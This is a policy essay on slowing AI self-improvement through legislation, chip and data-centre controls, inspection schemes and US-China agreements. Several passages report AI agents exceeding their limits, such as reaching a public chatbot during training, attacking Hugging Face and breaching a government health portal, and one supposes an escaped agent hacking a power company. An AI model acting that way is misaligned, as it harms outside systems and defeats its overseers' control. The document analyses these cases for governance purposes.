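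The line between the two would also be easy to blur. A company could have one employee approve each plan its AI produced and claim that a person was in charge. To apply Ball's standard of control in practice, a regulator might check whether staff could explain the main changes in a new model, how often they rejected the AI's proposals, and whether they could stop the AI's work and still continue it themselves. A rule based on such checks would be harder to evade than one that only required a person to be involved.

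Amodei's plan uses both ideas without Ball's terms. He calls it dangerous for any company to let AI build a successor with no human involvement, which is strong recursion, but his waiting period slows weak recursion. This reasoning is sound if weak recursion gradually leads to strong recursion, because a rule that applied only to strong recursion might begin too late.

### Executive Order 14409 and the next Congress

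None of these mandatory rules fits the Trump administration's current policy. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and says that nothing in it shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes this clause as a rule about how officials may interpret the order. The clause therefore prevents agencies from using the order as a basis for licensing, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

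The order instead invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that is excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not qualify.

The administration hesitated before taking this position. An early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one asked for 90 days. Lennett reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected.

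A voluntary system can still become hard to refuse. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that companies with federal contracts may in practice have to take part. By October the administration had an unpublished framework, which Conner (2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. If that is right, the United States may have some of the disadvantages of licensing, including the risk that the government will punish a company it dislikes, without public rules that anyone could check or challenge.

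By December 2026, neither version of the Sanders-Casar bill had become law. The Senate version had gone to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders plans to revive his in January. The new Democratic majorities improve the chance of a vote. But Punto Informatico points out that Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it would take two-thirds of both chambers. A mandatory pause is therefore unlikely while he opposes one, unless many Republicans come to support it.

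### Medicine, rivals and incumbents

Opponents argue that limits would lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Ball expects better AI to bring a revolution in biomedicine soon, and warns that the skill in synthetic biology that makes a system dangerous is also the one medicine needs. How much a rule would slow medicine depends on its design. A waiting period restricts only work on future AI, so a drug company could use a new model from the first day, but later models would arrive more slowly. A pause on all training above 10^25 calculations would slow medicine more. Casar replies that his bill would not stop all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Doctors and chemists would keep the models already released, and small specialised models would stay legal, but medicine would go without whatever a larger general model could add.

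The next objection is that a country that slows down will lose its lead to rivals. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A single 75-day wait would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of such a lead if China didn't slow as well. The six months gained in the worked example would use up at least half of it. Amodei's answer is to combine a domestic law with chip export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements. Both answers rely on measures beyond the domestic rule itself. A law that binds every American company does at least remove the fear of losing to an American competitor.

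Limits could also favour the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, voiced what many critics of Amodei's plan suspected, that regulating companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down. The plan exempts smaller companies, which weakens the first complaint but doesn't remove it, since a newcomer would face the full requirements on reaching the frontier. But a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leader and spare a company that was catching up, while the court-ordered freeze would do the opposite.

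Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger. Officials who can block any training run can also use that power to favour one company, so the law would have to limit it. Published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, but they would also slow decisions, which is a real drawback when a company might complete a new model every few weeks.

### What happened when companies slowed down

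Companies imposed several limits on themselves in 2026. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes this to the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after incidents that included an agent reaching a public chatbot during a training task.

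Anthropic's delay was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident caused it. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to The Straits Times, it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Full internal deployment is the step that matters most for automated research.

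So developers can stop expensive work at short notice, and the time can be useful. One company had 18,000 security problems to fix, so it had evidently been moving too fast for its own defences. But each pause covered only the activities the company chose. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models while they slowed, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the month it announced its delay. By the end of November, OpenAI had classed its GPT-6.2 Astra model as high in self-improvement. Nobody has published a measurement of how much any of these pauses slowed progress, and METR's study of Anthropic ended before the six-week delay began.

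Not all rivals slowed down too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that Meta was speeding up when OpenAI slowed down in August. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls his company's six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both companies have an interest in saying this, but Google's releases support their claims.

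Amodei hopes that good practice at Anthropic will spread to its competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's best practice is still far from adequate, and that by racing to set an example the company also makes others race. Amodei presents his voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that refuses could endanger everyone.

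Many employees of AI companies agree that the companies can't settle this alone. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, report that more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier AI company signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

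## Controlling chips, data centres and electricity

A pause or a waiting period is easier to enforce if the government knows who has enough chips to break it. Controlling hardware can also affect companies in countries where the government's laws don't apply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI by controlling hardware. They argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Frontier work is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to one, the RSA method of encryption.

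Very few firms make advanced chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips manufactured for other companies. To print the finest patterns on chips, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia has had more than 90% of the market for designing AI chips for data centres. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect the supply of AI chips almost everywhere.

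Sastry and colleagues wrote when policymakers worried mostly about large training runs. AI developers now use much more of their research compute to run AI systems that write code and carry out experiments. Some hardware controls that would stop a large training run would barely slow this work.

### Export controls

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports that in December 2024 the United States extended the equipment rules to more foreign-made machines that depend on American technology, and added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

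A ban on chip sales stops new deliveries but leaves a company with the chips it already has. Suppose its compute would otherwise have grown 3.7-fold in a year, as OpenAI's recently did. A month into a complete ban, the company would have about 90% of the compute it would have had without the ban. After a year it would have 27%, and after two years 7%. A ban that began when an intelligence explosion was already under way might therefore come too late. Controls on chip-making equipment take even longer to work, because factories keep using the machines they own. But a rival would also need longer to get around them, since extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

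American policy is far from a complete ban. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department now reviews applications case by case and limits shipments to half the number the seller supplies to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

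Many of these approvals may never have led to a delivery. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that Chinese companies had held back from buying after guidance from their own government. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. For much of 2026, then, China's import policy seems to have limited H200 deliveries more than American licensing did.

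Export controls don't slow the American companies that have gone furthest in automating AI research. They may help indirectly, because a longer lead over China could make the United States more willing to slow its own companies. But the United States could also use the lead to keep going at full speed.

### Registers of chips and clusters

An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the government the location and computing power of their large clusters. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register that would track each advanced chip from the factory through every resale. Manufacturers would give each chip an identifier that is hard to remove. Because a secret factory for advanced chips would be extremely difficult to build, the register could cover nearly all new production, though it would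 miss many chips already sold.

A register helps other controls work by showing a government which buildings to inspect and which chips have disappeared, though it doesn't itself take compute away from anyone. It would also be an obvious target for spies, since it would show what every company and country had. Parts of the idea are already moving forward. A proposal in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

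### Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

A company that can't buy chips can often rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy, then sold those companies computing time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that, by the end of 2027, China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The institute made this forecast before the latest American rule.

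That rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

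The limit is low by the standards of frontier training. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would take just over a year to reach 10^25 calculations, the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill starts to apply. But the limit is oddly strict compared with the H200 policy, under which the Commerce Department approved sales of 150,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent and its subsidiaries. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so Tencent was allowed to buy about 200 times the computing power it could rent from one data centre without triggering the new requirement.

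Data centres that already provide more than this to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule could therefore reduce a customer's research compute within months, much faster than a ban on new chips. It could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that the export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, and that it had asked Congress for more authority. The department now says its 2023 rule already covered such rentals. The House has passed a bill that would settle the question, but it lapses if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends.

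The new rule targets foreign customers. A similar domestic rule could require cloud providers to report any customer whose use passed a set level. This would help a government find new developers that owned no data centres, but it would not slow them unless the government also had the power to impose limits.

### Grid connections and planning permission

Texas showed in 2026 how quickly a state can keep new data centres from getting power. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centre projects waiting to join the main Texas grid. The same day the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that this pause had ended. A separate pause on environmental permits ended in mid-November. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December,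 and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss its findings a week later.

The research firm BNEF estimates that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Many other projects in the queue will probably never be built. In August the queue exceeded 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand, and in September ERCOT excluded projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from its first planning study. The pause immediately affects data centres that are finished and waiting to be switched on, but for those still being planned, any effect on research compute would come years later. Data centres that already have power lose nothing, and those that generate all their own electricity may be exempt.

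Local voters went further on 3 November, favouring new limits or requirements on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many set a cap of 25 megawatts. Some last only 180 days, while one in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports. The effect on total supply has been small so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans nationwide had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027.

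Texas and these voters were acting on local concerns, not trying to prevent an intelligence explosion. Abbott said he wanted to protect the grid, water supplies and communities. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organiser in Florida who kept hearing about utility bills on people's doorsteps. Limits designed for these purposes are poorly suited to restricting AI research. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a 25-megawatt data centre can run about 18,000 of them, 24 times the limit in the new export rule. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays. Local limits may also help the leading companies, since existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to build.

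The Texas audit could still be a useful model. It requires developers to disclose who owns a project and how much power it will use, which is much of what a register of large clusters would need. A state that wanted to monitor AI research could also ask what the chips would be used for, and approve the grid connection only if it could check the answer.

### Controls inside chips and orders to stop work

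Governments could also require manufacturers to build controls into chips. One proposal would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside a small group, which would make it impractical to train a large model on thousands of chips. Another control would let an authority disable chips remotely. A third would prevent chips from starting a large training run until several parties, such as the developer and a regulator, had approved it.

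These controls would take years to introduce, because companies would have to design, test and manufacture new chips while the old ones kept running. But if a company's compute kept growing 3.7-fold a year, the new chips would supply 73% of it a year after the old design stopped being made and sold. The limit on data exchange would do little to slow automated research, since one copy of a model can run on a small group of chips. Remote control would affect every kind of work, but would also make the chips harder to sell abroad. Engadget reports that the Chinese government already worries about hidden vulnerabilities in H200s, which pass through the United States before delivery.

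An order to stop a particular research workload would be faster and more selective. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare such options with data centre operators and AI companies. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes, so a government could stop an automated research project while hospitals and other customers in the same building kept their service. To do this in an emergency, the government would need legal authority, a data centre contact who is always available, and an agreed way to prove that an order is real. The order would also have to cover the project wherever it ran, since the developer could otherwise restart it from a saved copy in another building. Google and some other developers run their own data centres, so the government would have to rely on those companies to stop their own projects.

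### Telling research from ordinary service

An order to stop research is useful only if someone can identify the research. The operator of a data centre can see how many chips a customer uses, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. Sastry and colleagues explain that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model usually reads data stored on site. This difference helps identify a large training run, but it doesn't distinguish an AI system doing research from one doing other work.

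| Work on the chips | What an operator might see | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, with little internet traffic | A large scientific simulation |
| Research experiments | Many shorter training jobs | A university or start-up training small models |
| Reinforcement learning | Models producing many answers, with regular updates to the model | A mixture of customer service and ordinary training |
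| AI researchers at work | Models writing code and reading results | A software company's programming agents |
| Service to customers | Internet traffic that rises and falls with demand | Staff using a model from outside the building |

An AI system that improves a training algorithm and one that fixes a bank's payment software may use the same model, run on the same kind of chip and write code in the same language. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to know who sent the request and what it was for. The developer's records usually include who sent it, because the developer has to distinguish its staff from paying customers to send bills.

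An inspector could use these records to check a developer's account of how it uses its chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and claims that 70,000 serve customers. If bills and usage logs account for only 50,000, the developer has to explain what the other 20,000 are doing. The developer might try to hide research by selling computing time to a company it secretly controls, so the inspector would also have to check who the largest customers were. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that could produce secure logs of their work, which would make records harder to falsify. The inspector would then need to read only a sample of the developer's internal requests, and customers' data could stay private.

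This is still a long way from a working system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual halt to frontier AI, lists as an open question how governments could monitor the compute they know about. The new American export rule already depends on a distinction of this kind, because it exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. But those systems differ from language models far more than a programming agent differs from one that does AI research.

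A government that couldn't tell a developer's research compute from the compute that serves its customers could limit the total. This would be much easier to enforce than a limit on research compute alone, but customers would lose service too, and the developer could protect its research by cutting service first. The limit would therefore have to be very strict before the government could be sure it was slowing research.

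### Better algorithms, smuggling and rival chips

Hardware limits also weaken as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, a company that loses 90% of its compute can match its earlier results after about 25 months. If progress were ten times as fast, recovery would take about two and a half months. A government that wants to keep everyone below a given level of capability would have to keep tightening its limits, and might soon have to regulate quite small clusters. A government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival has an easier task, because its own companies benefit from better software too.

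Some chips will also escape control. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department gave up in early 2025 on enforcing Biden's global licensing rule for AI chips, but didn't replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres used by Chinese AI companies received restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. Much of this leak resulted from political choices, so better tracking technology alone wouldn't have prevented it.

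Scattered chips are more useful for automated research than for training a large model. A training run needs fast connections between chips, but automated researchers can work on separate tasks and exchange short messages. A restricted company could rent 700 chips in each of 20 data centres, 14,000 in total, without reaching the export limit in any of them. The export rule does add together data centres that share computing resources or workloads, but officials would first have to discover that the 20 contracts belonged to one project.

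Restrictions may also encourage a rival to build its own chips. When the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9%, because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how Chinese companies worked harder on their own AI chips after the first bans, and how some American officials came to think that selling China older chips would slow this effort. Beijing then told companies to hold back from buying the H200 even after Washington allowed it, which doesn't support the officials' view. China was investing heavily in chips before the controls began, so the restrictions have probably sped up an effort that would have continued anyway.

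China can retaliate as well. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that a truce over China's exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, expires on 10 January 2027.

A rival's chip industry matters more the later an intelligence explosion comes, because new factories and machines take years to develop. If the explosion came within two or three years, China would still depend heavily on foreign chips, and the controls would limit its research compute when it mattered most. If it came in ten years, China might have a supply of advanced chips that no other government could cut off.

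## Agreements and deterrence between states

Chip controls slow a rival only until it can make enough chips of its own, and they don't slow the country that imposes them. To slow an intelligence explosion everywhere, the leading states would have to agree to slow down or deter each other from going faster. The United States and China could both prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still race, because each fears being the only one to slow down.

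### The race as a payoff table

Suppose two equally matched states, A and B, can each race or slow down. The winner of a race gets 10 points and the loser gets 2. If both slow down, they share the benefits and get 7 each. A state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. But any race carries a risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table gives the average scores at two levels of this risk, with A's first.

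| What the states do | 10% danger | 40% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| Only A races | 9 and 1.8 | 6 and 1.2 |
| Only B races | 1.8 and 9 | 1.2 and 6 |
| Both race | 5.4 and 5.4 | 3.6 and 3.6 |

At 10% danger, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 9 points instead of 7 if B slows down, and 5.4 instead of 1.8 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 5.4 each, although each would have got 7 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

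At 40% danger, A would rather slow down if B does too, because racing alone would bring it only 6 points. It would still race if it expected B to race, so it slows down only if it is at least 71% confident that B will too. A starts to prefer a mutual slowdown to racing alone when its leaders believe the danger is above 30%, whether or not they are right.

Detection can also deter states from breaking an agreement. Suppose the danger is 10%, and B races too as soon as it catches A cheating. A is then better off complying if the chance of detection is above 56%. But B has to detect the cheating before A's lead becomes too large to close, which is harder once progress speeds up.

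The state in the lead has the most room to slow down but may be the least willing to. If A has a 90% chance of winning a race when the danger is 10%, racing brings A 8.3 points on average and B only 2.5. B then badly wants an agreement, but A would refuse one even if it trusted B completely. A would accept only if it estimated the danger at 24% or more.

### How far rivals and open models trail

If Amodei is right that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones at most, the United States is far from certain to win the race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, they thought the next developer would probably need a couple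 of years to catch up.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be closer behind. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that puts open models four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with Amodei's figure, though the choice of tests may explain the difference. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so the gap to a leader's newest system could be larger than either figure.

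Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied its weights. If an agreement froze the capabilities of the best models but let companies keep publishing weights, small states and private groups could have models near the frozen level within about four months. They would still need chips to do much research with these models, but whoever enforced the agreement would have to monitor many more people.

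### Incident channels and shared warnings

The United States and China have begun with something much smaller than a slowdown. When President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council writes "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

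An incident channel between governments could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and would have to guess whether somebody had ordered it. A quick call, backed by the agent's logs, might persuade them not to retaliate. Such accidents already cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

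The two governments have not agreed on what would require a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a call would be likely if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date and didn't say what information each side would share.

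Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn its rival about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after the target began tracking it, and California normally gives companies 15 days to report.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command. He announced no limit on the pace of development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch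 up.

Chan and colleagues suggest that states also adopt norms for reporting early-warning indicators, such as how much AI research is done by AI. Shared indicators could convince both governments that the danger is real, and at 40% danger in the payoff table, the two states lack only trust in each other. But the same figures could frighten the state that is behind. If Washington told Beijing that an American company's rate of progress had doubled, Beijing might conclude that it had to race harder. Indicators would therefore work better if both sides had already agreed on how to respond to a rise.

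### What inspectors could check

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. They think that with a serious effort, states could verify rules on development in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre, and a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected and that could analyse secret records without revealing them.

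| What an agreement might limit | How states could check it today | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Inspectors at the few factories that make them; sales records | Identifiers that owners can't remove |
| Undeclared data centres | Power use, spying, whistleblowers, surprise inspections | A reliable way to find small sites |
| Large training runs | Inspectors with constant physical access | Monitoring hardware; a neutral data centre |
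| Research on algorithms | Interviews with researchers; whistleblowers | A way to detect research that needs little computing power |

Hardware for monitoring an agreement is a problem because each side fears that the other's spies have tampered with it. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals are very unlikely to trust the same chips but can agree to physical inspection. It describes a system that uses an optical splitter, a simple part that copies the light passing through a network cable.

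*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how an inspector could check a data centre's work. The data centre's operator stores records of the work and gives the inspector only a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Later, the inspector picks some records at random. The operator enters them into a secure computer, which outputs a result in an agreed format, for example that the chips were running a declared model. The inspector doesn't see business secrets or customers' data.

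Random checks are good at catching large violations. If a state falsified 1% of its records and the inspector checked 300, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If the state falsified 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%. Neither figure applies if the cheating happens in a building the inspector doesn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft of the same system, leaves undeclared data centres out of its scope, though it describes them as a very important problem.

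Even with perfect records, inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which operators can't reliably do today. Governments have so far done little to fund the missing verification tools, which AI company employees requested in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Building these tools wouldn't commit anyone to a slowdown, but even two governments that wanted a slowdown would struggle to sustain it without them.

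### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand, and then use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper by MIRI researchers, calls the result a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. It would last, possibly for decades, until the field can justify confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk.

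Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, drafted an agreement that would put this into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Members would first find existing chips and track all new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill would apply. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

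The limits are fairly consistent with one another. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 calculations and about five years to reach 10^24. But better software would make the limits ineffective. If efficiency kept tripling each year, then after a little over four years a developer could get the results of a 10^24 run with 10^22 calculations, without being monitored. A single discovery can also raise efficiency suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

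They therefore want to ban the research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so states could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They admit this is controversial. The ban would also be the hardest part to enforce, since an idea for a better algorithm can be written down in a notebook. A ban broad enough to work would probably cover harmless research too.

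If a country refused to join, the coalition would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could go on to disrupt the country's AI projects. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it can only extend a deal between them to other countries, not replace one. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei warned the council about the risks of AI on 23 September.

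In their draft, Scher and colleagues wrote that states should halt training before companies built AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, states would have to control what existing models did as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks. A year later, Anthropic reports that its models lead about a quarter of its AI research. A halt on training would still prevent the largest experiments, but researchers with today's models and a small hidden cluster could do more than Scher and colleagues assumed.

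Its supporters accept these drawbacks because they consider extinction likely without a halt, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify halting. In the payoff table, though, a government that believed the chance was 10% would still be tempted to cheat. A halt would require leaders to believe either that extinction was much more likely than that or that they couldn't fool inspectors.

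### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

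Plan A begins with each country declaring its computing power and the world pausing all new training. In the scenario, the pause lasts about six months in 2029. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips, and move them to "whitesites", licensed data centres where each side can send auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

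In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", with two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run models for customers and may use only approved models. Research data centres can train new models, and AI systems that do AI research must run there. This would make it easier to tell research from ordinary service, because someone who used an approved model to write a new training algorithm would still have to test it where auditors could see.

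Companies would publish nearly all their algorithms but keep the models' weights secret. A company that found a better method would gain no lead from it, so it would have less reason to race. To prevent theft of the weights, the research sites would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need about four months to copy a ten-terabyte model.

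The two governments would set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment. They would go on to superintelligence only when they were very confident in the results. Even on this slow path, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

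The authors call a complete and lasting halt "Plan S". They are sympathetic to it but expect it to collapse within a decade or so, as arms treaties often do. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after barely two years. They also worry about secret projects. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends on the limits on new algorithms. If software efficiency kept tripling each year and the secret project could use the improvements, 1.5% of the chips could do the work of all of them in under four years.

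To discourage cheating, each country would put its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The plan's term for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, criticises Plan A because a later breakdown of the deal would lead to a faster intelligence explosion. The plan holds back software while companies keep building data centres, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimates, each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before the buildup would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day, so inspectors who needed three days to confirm a violation would be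 too late.

Davidson also doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and destroying the American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own in return. The United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation stops both sides from attacking, but here it would protect the cheater. He suggests AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would destroy much of the world's computing power with nobody able to stop it.

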